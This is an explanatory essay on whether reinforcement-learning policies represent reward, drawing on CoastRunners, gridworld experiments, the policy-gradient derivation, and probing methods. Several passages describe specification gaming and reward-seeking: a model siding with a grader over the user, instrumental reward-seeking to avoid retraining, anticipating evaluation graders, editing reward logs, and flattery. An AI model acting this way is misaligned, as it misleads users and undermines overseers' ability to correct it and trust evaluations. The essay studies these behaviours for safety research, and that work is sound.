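# Can a Policy Earn High Reward Without Representing Reward? How Situational Awareness Changes the Answer

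## Reward, policies and the boat that circled instead of racing

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This score is called the reward. People who use RL often describe the trained system as wanting reward, or as trying to get as much of it as possible. That may or may not be true of a given system, and much depends on whether a system can score well without containing anything that stands for the score.

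*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, an RL agent that the company trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with finishing quickly, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games with the score as the reward.

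In the boat-racing game, the agent earned a high score by circling instead of racing. It found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it moved in a wide circle there, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, its score averaged 20 percent above human players' scores and was higher than anyone can reach by completing the course normally.

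Circling can earn more reward than racing, as some invented numbers show. If a course has sixty targets, a boat that finishes the race collects at most sixty. A boat that circles through three targets every five seconds matches that total after a hundred seconds and keeps scoring. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such surprises, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that the layout matters as much as the scoring rule, because without the lagoon the agent would probably not have learned to circle.

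The boat may have circled because some state inside its network tracked points and circling brought points. Or training may have left it with only a set of reactions (steer at a target ahead, keep turning when the target is gone), with nothing inside the network representing points. The boat would trace the same circle either way. Dharna and colleagues, retelling the story, write that algorithms "are simply trying to maximize their score". That is a fair description of the training algorithm, but applying it to the boat assumes the first explanation.

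### Where the reward goes

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. The policy takes in an *observation*, the part of the world's state the agent has access to, and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. In a video game, the observation is usually the screen image and the actions are key presses. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

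The *reward* is a number attached to each step, and the *return* is the total over a run. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below one. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. If π is the policy and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, training looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

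J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the formula has no term for that, so a policy could get a high J without finishing. J depends only on what a policy π does, so two policies that behave alike in training get the same J even if they work differently inside.

The *grader* is whatever computes the reward. For the boat, it was a program that passed on the points. It can also be a test suite, another model, or a person. In one experiment recounted by Dharna and colleagues, people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated claw and picked the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object.

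Textbooks tend to describe reward as something the agent receives. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, which opens an introductory course, describes an agent that perceives a reward signal and has the goal of maximising its return. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) follows the field's standard textbook in treating the reward signal as what defines the agent's goal. In these descriptions, "agent" covers both the policy and the algorithm that trains it. The distinction is useful because in the common methods only the algorithm needs the reward. The course's formula for a policy takes the observation as input and has no term for reward.

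The training code shows the split between reward and policy. OpenAI ran its game experiments on a platform called Universe and released a starter agent for it, whose training file is *a3c.py*. At each step, the network receives the current screen and its own memory of earlier ones, and outputs an action. The game then returns a new screen, which goes to the network, and a reward, which goes into a log. After about twenty steps, the training routine uses the log to adjust the weights. The boat may have run on different code, but reward is usually handled this way.

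This does not settle the matter, because the starter network also outputs an estimate of the return still to come, which RL researchers call a *value function*. The training routine uses this estimate to judge whether a run went better or worse than expected. The network does not compute its action from the estimate, but the same layers feed both outputs, so those layers contain some information about future reward, whether or not it affects the steering.

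OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that the platform's agents saw pixels, while for many games separate software read the on-screen score and sent it along another channel as the reward. If CoastRunners worked that way, the running score was always visible in the policy's input. The policy didn't need to read the score to circle the lagoon, and it could have learned to ignore those few digits without earning less reward. Still, the code shows only that the reward itself was not an input, which doesn't mean the policy had no access to information about reward.

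### Selected by reward, or aiming at it

People often explain RL by comparing it to training a dog with biscuits. The dog gets a biscuit when it sits on command, and because it likes biscuits, it learns to sit for more of them. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), an essay written for AI safety researchers, compares RL to selective breeding instead. A breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do, kills the rest, and repeats the process. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command, although no dog has ever had a biscuit. On this view, reward is like the breeder's criterion: it determines which versions of the policy continue, but the policy never receives it.

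The comparison counters the assumption that a system trained on reward must want reward, but it is weaker evidence that such a system won't want it. The essay treats it as obvious that a model will learn some goal other than getting more reward, because the model never sees the reward. That does not follow. A dog that worked out what the breeder was doing and wanted to stay alive would also sit, and would pass every round of selection. A policy can likewise learn about its scoring from things it does observe, such as a counter in the corner of the screen or a test file in its working folder. Some researchers also feed the last reward back to the network as an input, in which case the model does see the reward.

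Every policy that RL produces has a history of being *selected by reward*, but we need separate evidence about how a policy chooses to show that it is *aiming at reward*. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggests testing this by offering the agent a choice between reward with the task undone and the task done with no reward. Turner calls an agent that reliably takes the reward a reward optimizer. Turner expected that RL would not, in general, produce reward optimizers, since reward strengthens whatever the agent was already doing when the reward arrived, and early on this is mostly picking up the trash or steering at the target. The argument covers one family of training methods, policy gradients, and Turner wrote at the time that starting from a pretrained language model would affect the argument in ways the essay had not analysed.

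The boat's behaviour is an example of specification gaming, also commonly called reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's cases, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, and it flipped the block over instead. The term leaves open what the system was aiming at. It covers a student who copies a classmate's homework knowing what the teacher will mark, and it also covers the arm, which need not have had any idea that it was being scored.

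The student, unlike the arm, has *situational awareness*: usable knowledge of what it is, how its developers train it and what situation it is in. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, stress that researchers can test for this in behaviour and that it implies nothing about consciousness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a very simple test: an instruction to answer in one language if the reader is an AI and in another if it is not. Knowing which instruction applies takes far less understanding than knowing how a grader works, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) puts an understanding of one's own training and reward signals only third on a five-level scale.

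### What changes with language models

In 2016, around the time of the boat, OpenAI described the standard RL procedure as initialising an agent from scratch and letting it twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials. Anything such an agent learned about its score had to come from the game.

Developers build language models in two stages. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. It learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning this way, with no grader judging whether it has completed a task. In the second stage, RL, the model gets a prompt and writes a response, a grader scores the response, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a second model trained to predict which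 answers people prefer or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result.

For a language model, the observation is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the model. The reward is usually a single number given at the end of the response.

Unlike the boat's policy, a language model does not start RL with no knowledge. Language models trained on internet text can describe deep learning and neural networks at length, as Ngo and colleagues note, and that text includes plenty about reward functions, test suites and agents that game them. A language model can therefore have the concept of reward before any RL. It may still never use that concept to decide anything, much as a driver may know how speed cameras work but keep to the limit out of habit. But we can't argue, as we easily could for the boat, that it is ignorant of scoring because it had nowhere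 to learn about it.

Unlike the boat, some models do use the concept of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a version of OpenAI's o3 model taken partway through RL, before any safety training. The user asks for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt reveals that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons through the conflict in writing and sides with the grader. The researchers picked this transcript because it is striking, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

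### Why the answer matters

Suppose someone changes CoastRunners so that the lagoon targets keep reappearing but no longer give points, then runs the trained boat without further training. A boat that only reacts to targets would keep circling, while one that steers by the score counter might leave because circling no longer raises the score. Nobody could have distinguished the two by their scores in training.

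Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. They call a policy reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior, and they accept that a model can earn consistently high reward without any of this. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions produce the same outputs. Their outputs differ when the grader is flawed, because the reward-seeker aims for what looks correct to the grader. They may also differ when no grader is present, but behavior in that case is harder to predict. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety research group, acknowledges that it is unclear what a model that cares only about reward would do when no reward is available. It might continue to act as though it were still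 in training.

The difference also affects whether the usual remedy works. A developer who finds a model relying on the wrong cue can normally add training examples in which following that cue and pursuing the intended goal require different actions. This would work on a boat that steers toward targets, but it may not change a model that correctly anticipates its grader. That model would already give the answers the new examples reward, so the training algorithm would have nothing to correct. Safety evaluations have a similar weakness because a model could anticipate their graders too.

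A policy can be unsafe even if it has no representation of reward. The boat's policy may well not have represented its score, and the boat still spent its time on fire. Redwood Research argues that models that do seek reward on the task in front of them would probably give themselves away early, for instance by taking an open chance to set their own reward to the maximum. Whether a policy represents reward does matter for predicting which changes to the scoring, or to what a model believes about the scoring, will change its behaviour.

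Answering the question for a particular policy starts with deciding what counts as representing reward, since a value estimate, a glance at a score counter and a written plan to please a grader are different things. The next step is to ask whether a policy can score highly without any such representation, which simple agents in gridworlds (small games played on a board of squares) can help to show, and under what conditions it cannot. It then matters how much information the policy has about its own scoring, and whether training tends to favour policies that use it. The last step is to test the policy by separating reward from the things that usually accompany it, changing what the model believes its grader rewards, and looking inside the network for a representation of reward itself.

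## Deciding what counts as representing reward

Whether a policy can earn high reward without representing reward depends on what "represent" means, and people use the word very differently. In machine learning it often covers any internal state of a network, so a policy would qualify just by having activations. Other people would say that a policy represents reward only if it tries to get reward. By that standard the answer is clearly yes, since a policy can earn high reward by steering a boat in circles around a lagoon out of habit.

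*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes a middle course by turning the stricter notion of representation used by philosophers of cognitive science into tests for language models. It sets three criteria: a pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. These criteria apply to one property at a time, but "reward" can refer to several different properties.

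### Reward, value, correlates and the grader

The *immediate reward* is the number assigned to the current step, and the *grader* is whatever produces it. *Value* is the expected return from the current state onward, so it depends on what the policy will do next. A spot in the lagoon has higher value for a boat that circles there than for one that passes through. A *correlate of reward* is a feature of the world that tended to occur with reward in training, like a target in front of the boat.

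These differ even in a simple case. Suppose the boat hits a one-point target every twenty steps and γ is 0.99. The immediate reward is zero on nineteen steps out of twenty, while the value stays between about 4.5 and 5.5. A signal that is steadily high in the lagoon and low on the open course may represent value, or it may represent being in the lagoon, which is only a correlate. It does not represent points, because a signal for points would rise only when the boat hits a target. The same grader program scored every run, so nothing in training could have taught the network to tell one grader from another.

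### Four grades

A policy can have more or less to do with reward, and it helps to give the main possibilities names:

1. *Decodable*: a researcher can read information about reward off the network's activations.
2. *Used*: that information affects what the policy does.
3. *Grader modelled*: the policy has a model of the scoring process as something distinct from the task, and this model affects what it does.
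4. *Pursued*: reward is what the policy is after, for itself or as a means to something else.

To find out whether reward is decodable, a researcher records activations over many runs and trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. What matters is the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. If a point arrives on one step in twenty, H(Z) is about 0.29 bits. Accuracy can mislead, because a probe that always answers "no point" is right 95 percent of the time but extracts no information. Harding uses the probe's average loss on inputs outside its training data. Subtracting that loss from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about Z.

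This test is easy to pass. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes the objection that correlations are easy to find and don't guarantee that a network represents a particular thing. If the running score was on the boat's screen, the digits went into the network's first layer, and a powerful enough probe could have read them from that layer whatever the rest of the network did with them. For this reason, researchers often prefer very simple probes, which can't compute much themselves.

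Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives an example of information that nothing uses. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone walking with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Similarly, the value estimate in OpenAI's starter agent could carry information about reward without representing it, if the estimate doesn't affect which way the agent steers.

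To test whether a policy uses some information, a researcher can change its activations and observe how its behavior changes. In Harding's ideal version, the researcher reduces the information about one property, as judged by every plausible probe, and leaves the information about all other properties alone. The policy should then get worse in a way that matches the missing information. A language model that has lost information about whether a subject is singular should become less reliable at choosing between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" instead, the researcher has damaged something else. A boat that used information about points should stop distinguishing targets that give points from targets that don't. If it only got worse at steering, we would not learn whether it had used that information.

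Some properties always occur together in training. Hitting a target always earned the boat points, so the network may use one internal state for both, in which case nobody can remove "points" and leave "target hit" in place. Harding accepts that when two properties go together in the training data, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of them the network represents. Better probes would not resolve this, but finding or building inputs on which the two properties differ can help.

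Using a representation doesn't require using it successfully. Yetman points out that someone who lines up a map backwards will reliably get lost, and that it would be odd to say they have no map. A policy could likewise represent reward in this sense and earn very little.

Using information about reward is not enough to model the grader; the policy must also represent scoring as separate from the task, so that it can predict that the two may conflict. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as requiring such a model, though it may be of the reward signal or the oversight process instead of the grader. They also count evaluation graders and deployment monitors as graders, and they distinguish graders from the user, who talks to the model, and the developer, who trains it. They treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the setting. The same model might rely on rules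 of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training.

The matching test is to change what the policy believes about the grader, hold the task and everyone else's wishes fixed, and see whether its behaviour changes. The behaviour may shift toward or away from what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might reason about oversight and then act against the grader's preferences to serve other values. Such a model represents its grader but isn't seeking reward.

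### Being wrong about reward

Harding's criterion that a representation must be capable of being wrong is the most disputed of the three. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that requiring information in this sense would rule out misrepresentation. Mutual information avoids this problem because it is a property of a whole pattern of activations across many inputs, and a single activation can be wrong even when the pattern is reliable. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats Harding's criterion as redundant for its purposes, and Yetman's list of conditions omits it. The criterion seems worth keeping for reward, because a policy's mistakes can reveal what it was tracking.

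Such a mistake is easiest to see in PlaNet, a 2018 agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration. PlaNet learns three models. One estimates the current state from past observations and actions, one predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and one, written p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in a given state. At each step the agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest totals.

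If PlaNet's reward model predicts 5 for a state whose actual reward is 1, PlaNet misrepresents its reward. To apply Harding's test for misrepresentation, a researcher can correct the prediction, change nothing else and see whether the agent does better. Improving other parts of the agent would not fix the error. Ngo and colleagues note that if the reward model is biased, a better model of how states change could do harm, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

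The boat is a harder case. Suppose the lagoon targets stop giving points and the boat keeps circling. It may be steering by an internal state that wrongly predicts points, in which case it misrepresents reward. Or it may correctly represent where the targets are and represent nothing about reward. To find out, a researcher would have to switch the points signal to "no points" without changing the signal for "target ahead". If the boat then left the lagoon, it had been misrepresenting reward; if it kept circling, it had never been steering by reward. If nobody can change one signal without the other, the case is again indeterminate. Some philosophers would not call the continued circling an error, since the network is working as training shaped it and only the world has changed.

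We can learn more from mistakes when the policy is a language model. Højmark and colleagues report that the written reasoning of current models suggests they are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. Suppose a model adds strange formatting to its answer that would satisfy a checking script, but no such script exists. The formatting helps neither the user nor any real grader, so a false belief about a grader is a natural explanation. It could also be a habit left over from training, if an earlier script checked for that formatting. Telling the model that there is no script could help distinguish these explanations, because a habit would probably persist and a belief might not.

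### Reward as a goal

A policy could know exactly what earns reward without pursuing it. Yetman limits the account to belief-like representations, which are supposed to fit the world, and sets aside desire-like ones, which the world is supposed to fit. So we can't use the criteria so far to determine whether a policy pursues reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner identifies a reward optimizer by its choices between reward and the task, and allows that it may contain no explicit representation of reward and no process that searches for reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe a reward-seeking motivation as one that votes for actions it believes will lead to high reward. They offer this as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the AI contains anything shaped like a motivation or a belief.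 Redwood Research similarly says that an AI that seeks return can cache most of its reasoning, so that it behaves as though it wanted return without working out how to get it each time.

Under these behavioural definitions, a policy might pursue reward and still fail the tests for representing it. How far this is possible depends on the range of choices the policy faces. An agent that has learned to press a particular button will pass a test with that button by reflex, but fail when the reward comes from a lever instead. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would be different each time, but a single explanation covers every case if the squirrel represents its goal and its surroundings. The same kind of explanation would fit an agent that found its way to reward by buttons, levers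 and routes it had never seen.

Ngo and colleagues define another property, planning towards *internally represented goals*. A policy does this if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. This definition requires more of the policy's internals than Turner's does, but it doesn't restrict what the goal is. A boat-racing policy that planned how to reach the finishing line would meet the definition without representing reward.

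PlaNet meets the definition if its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, but Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear what such agents learned. PlaNet ranks plans by predicted reward, so it pursues whatever its reward model scores highly, which may be only a correlate of reward. If someone froze the reward model and switched off the real reward, PlaNet would keep heading for the same states, because the frozen model would still predict reward there.

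PlaNet probably falls outside the definition that Højmark and colleagues use. It might seem to qualify, since representing the "reward signal" is enough, but they exclude specification gaming by systems without situational awareness and name the boat as an example. They also say the boundary isn't sharp, because situational awareness comes in degrees and models may divide up ideas like "grader" and "oversight" differently from us.

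A policy may pursue reward for its own sake (*terminal* reward-seeking) or as a means to something else (*instrumental* reward-seeking). Ngo and colleagues give two reasons why a policy with an unrelated long-term goal might want high reward during training. Its supervisors would be more likely to trust and deploy it, and the training algorithm would be less likely to change its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds as reward-seeking, because under oversight both act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. But an instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to keep satisfying a grader that could no longer affect anything it cared about.

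One way to distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants to keep its influence is to offer high reward, openly and credibly, for behaviour that developers would then try to train away. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the reward-seeker to accept and the other model to refuse to avoid detection. A model that seeks reward in order to protect its goals should presumably refuse too. These predictions assume that the model believes the offer, which it has good reason to doubt.

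Even for a terminal seeker, "reward" could mean several things. The AI might want the number in the log files, which it could raise by editing the logs without affecting training, or the number that training actually uses. Redwood Research also counts AIs that want the score a reward model would give, or simply to do well by the training criteria. These differences may never show in ordinary behaviour. If a language model gets a single reward at the end of an episode, a model that wants the return on its current action behaves the same way as one that wants the reward for the whole episode.

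### Grading the boat, PlaNet and a flattering chatbot

Language models trained on human ratings often agree with a person's stated views, whether or not those views are true. A model may do this out of a habit that ratings happened to strengthen, because it is trying to please the person it is talking to, or because it has worked out that raters like agreement. Redwood Research suggests that an assistant could also sincerely try to do what the user wants, but training has led it to believe the user wants whatever gets rewarded. Such an assistant would behave mostly like a reward-seeker, but it might stop if somebody convinced it that the user wanted something else.

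| | Decodable | Used | Grader modelled | Pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling boat | Not known; likely if the network also estimated value | Not known | Very unlikely; the same program scored every run | Not known; targets and points always went together |
| PlaNet | Yes, as far as its reward model is accurate | Yes, by design | Not part of the design | It pursues high predicted reward; not known whether this comes to reward itself or a correlate |
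| Flattering chatbot | Probably; the person's stated view helps predict the rating | The stated view changes the answer; not known whether it does so as information about ratings | Not known | Not known |

PlaNet arguably pursues reward but has no evident model of a grader, so the grades do not form a strict sequence. For the chatbot, the most useful experiment would separate what users like from what raters reward. If the model learned that its raters mark down flattery while its users still enjoy it, a change in its answers would suggest that it models the grader. If it kept flattering, habit and a wish to please the user would both remain possible explanations.

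The CoastRunners boat nearly shows that a policy can earn high reward without one grade of representation, a model of what is scoring it. The boat earned more reward than human players, almost certainly without such a model. It is harder to say whether a policy can do that well without even using information about reward. CoastRunners is a poor test of this because nobody could score there without hitting targets.

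## Checking whether the score can be reached without representing reward

One example is enough to prove that a policy can earn high reward without representing reward. The example can come from a problem much smaller than CoastRunners, and the algebra of a common training method shows why such examples are possible.

### How reward enters a policy-gradient update

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. Let θ stand for the policy's weights and τ for one complete run, meaning the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. R(τ) is the return of that run. Training tries to raise the average return:

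J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

The sum covers every possible run, and P(τ; θ) is the probability that a policy with weights θ produces run τ. The algorithm needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The weights affect how likely a run is, but they don't affect what the run earns once it has happened. R(τ) therefore passes through the calculation as a constant:

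∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ; θ) R(τ)

Nobody can add up every possible run. But ∇P equals P ∇log P, and this turns the sum into an average over runs that the policy actually produces:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)]

The probability of a run is a long product: the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action given the state, and the chance of each next state given the action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the action terms in it depend on the weights, so the others vanish from the gradient:

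∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)]

REINFORCE estimates this average from a sample, which can be a single run, and moves the weights by a step size α:

θ ← θ + α R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The sum is the direction that makes the actions taken more likely, and the return only multiplies it. A return of 10 moves the weights ten times as far as a return of 1, a return of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative return makes the same actions less likely. The algorithm uses reward nowhere else and requires no information about how the grader computed it. When the policy next acts, it computes π(a | s; θ) from the state and the weights, without R as an input.

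### Two actions and two numbers

Suppose a policy has no input and chooses between two actions, A and B. A pays 1 and B pays nothing. The policy consists of two weights, called logits, and it picks A with this probability:

π(A) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

Both logits start at zero and the step size is 1. When the policy samples A, the gradient of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) for A's logit and the negative of that for B's. The first update therefore moves each logit by 0.5, in opposite directions, and the second moves each by 0.27.

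| | z_A | z_B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After sampling A once | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| After sampling A twice | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 |

Sampling B would have changed nothing, because the multiplier would have been zero. With more samples, the probability of A and the average reward both approach 1.

This policy fails even the weakest test for representing reward. It has no input, so its activations are the same every time it acts, and a probe reading them could do no better than guessing at anything that varies.

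The weights record reward only in the loose sense that A's logit rose because A earned reward. Starting from equal logits, sampling B once and getting a reward of −1 leaves exactly the same weights as sampling A once and getting a reward of 1. Anyone who inspected the policy afterwards could see that it favours A, but not whether training had rewarded A or penalised B.

### The gridworld Boat Race

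*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Boat Race, a miniature version of CoastRunners that requires a sequence of moves rather than a choice between two actions. A text map in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows a five-by-five board with walls around the edge and one wall in the centre, which leaves a ring of eight track tiles. The corner tiles are plain, the four tiles between them carry arrows pointing clockwise, and the boat starts in the top left corner. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction adds 3. The designers wanted the boat to complete laps, so they also measured net clockwise progress, but this measure doesn't affect the reward.

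A lap takes eight moves and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. The boat can also move right onto the first arrow and step back into the corner. Doing this four times also takes eight moves and earns 4. The rewards come in the same order (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so the two policies earn the same return even with discounting. Over an episode of 100 steps, either policy earns 50. This is the maximum for any policy, because no two arrow tiles touch and the boat can therefore enter one at most every other move.

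A fixed table from position to move is enough for the lap:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Corner (start): right | Arrow: right | Corner: down |
| **Middle** | Arrow: up | Wall | Arrow: down |
| **Bottom** | Corner: up | Arrow: left | Corner: left |

Anyone could fill in this table from a drawing of the track. It contains nothing about reward, and changing the reward for the arrows would not change any of its moves.

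A probe could still find reward in a policy that tracks its exact position, since a move from a corner nets 2 and a move from an arrow tile loses 1. But lapping doesn't require the exact position. Each corner in the table has the same move as the arrow tile after it, so the policy only needs to know which of four directions to move. In every direction, half the moves net 2 and half lose 1, so knowing the direction leaves the next reward as uncertain as before (one bit). A network that reduced its input to this four-way distinction would earn the maximum, and nothing it computed from the input would carry any information about the next reward.

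In this game, the exploit needs an internal state that lines up with reward, while the intended behaviour does not. The cheating policy has to go right from the corner and left from the arrow, so it must tell the two tiles apart, and that difference coincides exactly with whether the next move earns reward. It is indeterminate whether the internal state represents "on the arrow" or "no reward next", as in the cases that Harding describes.

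### What trained networks do in the Boat Race

The table proves that such a policy exists, but training may produce something else. Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each on a matrix of numbers describing the board. A2C is a policy-gradient method with a value estimator, while Rainbow learns to predict returns and acts on the predictions. Both agents went back and forth instead of doing laps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), the language model GPT-5-mini did the same when it played the game in text. The two behaviours earn the same reward, so reward can't explain why the agents favoured one. A likely reason is that going back and forth requires the right move in only two positions, so an agent exploring at random will find it sooner than a lap.

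Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, used a Boat Race network with 175 inputs. Each of the 25 squares has seven inputs, one for each thing it might contain, and no input gives the reward. Two layers of 64 units lead to one output for choosing moves and another for estimating value. A network trained on the arrow rewards alone finds the exploit on its own, so the researchers trained ten of these networks on net clockwise progress instead, and all ten learned to lap.

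Ten trained networks collect arrow payments at the highest possible rate, although their training never included those payments. The networks may still represent progress, which their training did reward. Huang and colleagues compared the policies' behavior but not the contents of their layers, so the proof depends on the handwritten table, not on these networks.

The researchers then changed the weights of each of the ten policies in small steps. Each step made the policy's choices differ more from the original's while keeping its estimated reward from the arrows about the same. If the estimate drifted, they corrected it before continuing. Three of the ten ended up as policies that step on and off a single arrow and make no net progress. A series of small changes can therefore turn a well-behaved policy into one that exploits the arrows, with hardly any change in reward along the way.

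In other networks, the same technique changed the internals but barely changed behaviour. Applied to an image classifier, it altered the weights by 1.3 percent and reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. By a standard measure of similarity, the altered model's internal representations were less like the original's than an untrained network's were. If networks with such different representations can earn a high score, the score is weak evidence about what a network represents.

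### A claw, a shield and a bucket

Some exploits seem to require an idea of the grader. The best example is a simulated claw that hovered between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) says such policies "trick the evaluators", wording that suggests the claw's policy had some notion of a person watching.

The training method doesn't require one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe two separate networks. The *reward predictor* learns from people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. It assigns a reward to each moment, adds these up for each clip, and turns the two totals into a probability that the person prefers the first:

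P(first) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the predictor gives the first clip a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The policy is a separate network that turns observations into actions, and a policy-gradient algorithm trains it with the predictor's output as the reward. The predictor represents human judgement, but it is outside the policy, which can run without it. The wording in OpenAI's post can obscure this, because it describes the prediction of how much a person would approve as each "agent's", treating the two networks as one.

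People judged the claw from a single viewpoint, as Dharna and colleagues note. If the camera never moves, being between the camera and the object means being at a certain offset from the object. A policy can win approval by bringing the claw to that offset, without representing a camera or a person. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. The lines changed what people approved of, and therefore what training reinforced, regardless of what the policy represented.

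Moving the camera without further training would have been more informative. A policy that had learned an offset would have kept the claw hovering in the old place. Following the camera would have required information about where it was, but even that would not show that the policy represented anyone's approval.

The StarCraft agents that Dharna and colleagues describe come closer to representing reward. Their designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and shoot them down again instead of killing the enemy. A rule such as "fire when the shield is up, wait when it is down" would produce this behavior. The rule depends on the shield's level, which is also roughly the amount of reward available. As with the boat's targets, finding out whether the agents tracked shields or reward would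 require ceasing to reward them, in a way the trained agents could detect, and seeing whether the behavior stopped. Neither tracking shields nor tracking reward involves a model of the grader.

Leike and colleagues built another gridworld in which an agent waters tomatoes by walking over them. At each step, a watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the reward depends on how many tomatoes *look* watered. One square holds a bucket that makes every tomato look watered while the agent stands there. A2C and Rainbow both learned to exploit it. The agent could work out its reward by counting the tomatoes that look watered, but it doesn't have to, because going to the bucket and staying there earns the maximum reward on every later step.

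### When the score is on the screen

Many video games display the score, which makes it harder to argue that a policy has no access to reward. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven Atari games they used, because an agent could easily have inferred the reward from it. They also hid the count of remaining enemies in one game and the speedometer in another, and they stopped telling agents when a life or an episode had ended, since that also reveals how well the agent is doing.

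Their agents still learned to play. In one set of runs, a program compared pairs of clips using the game's real score, and the agents learned only from those comparisons. They matched or came close to ordinary RL in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never caught up. So in at least some of these games, an agent can play well without seeing the score. A policy could still get clues about reward from other events on the screen, such as a brick disappearing.

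Some agents do use a score when they can see one. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied an A2C agent that played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, and found that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. To test whether the agent relied on the score, they changed the display in four ways: resetting the score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The harm was greatest when the numbers jumped around.

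The displayed score is the total of past rewards, so this agent used information about reward, but it may not have used it as information about reward. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or which move goes with which score. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route will have the same score at the same point every time, and it can use the score to work out where it is without treating the score as reward. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent that simply looked up moves by score should have had trouble with a frozen score too, and one that wanted a rising score should have done badly when the score fell.

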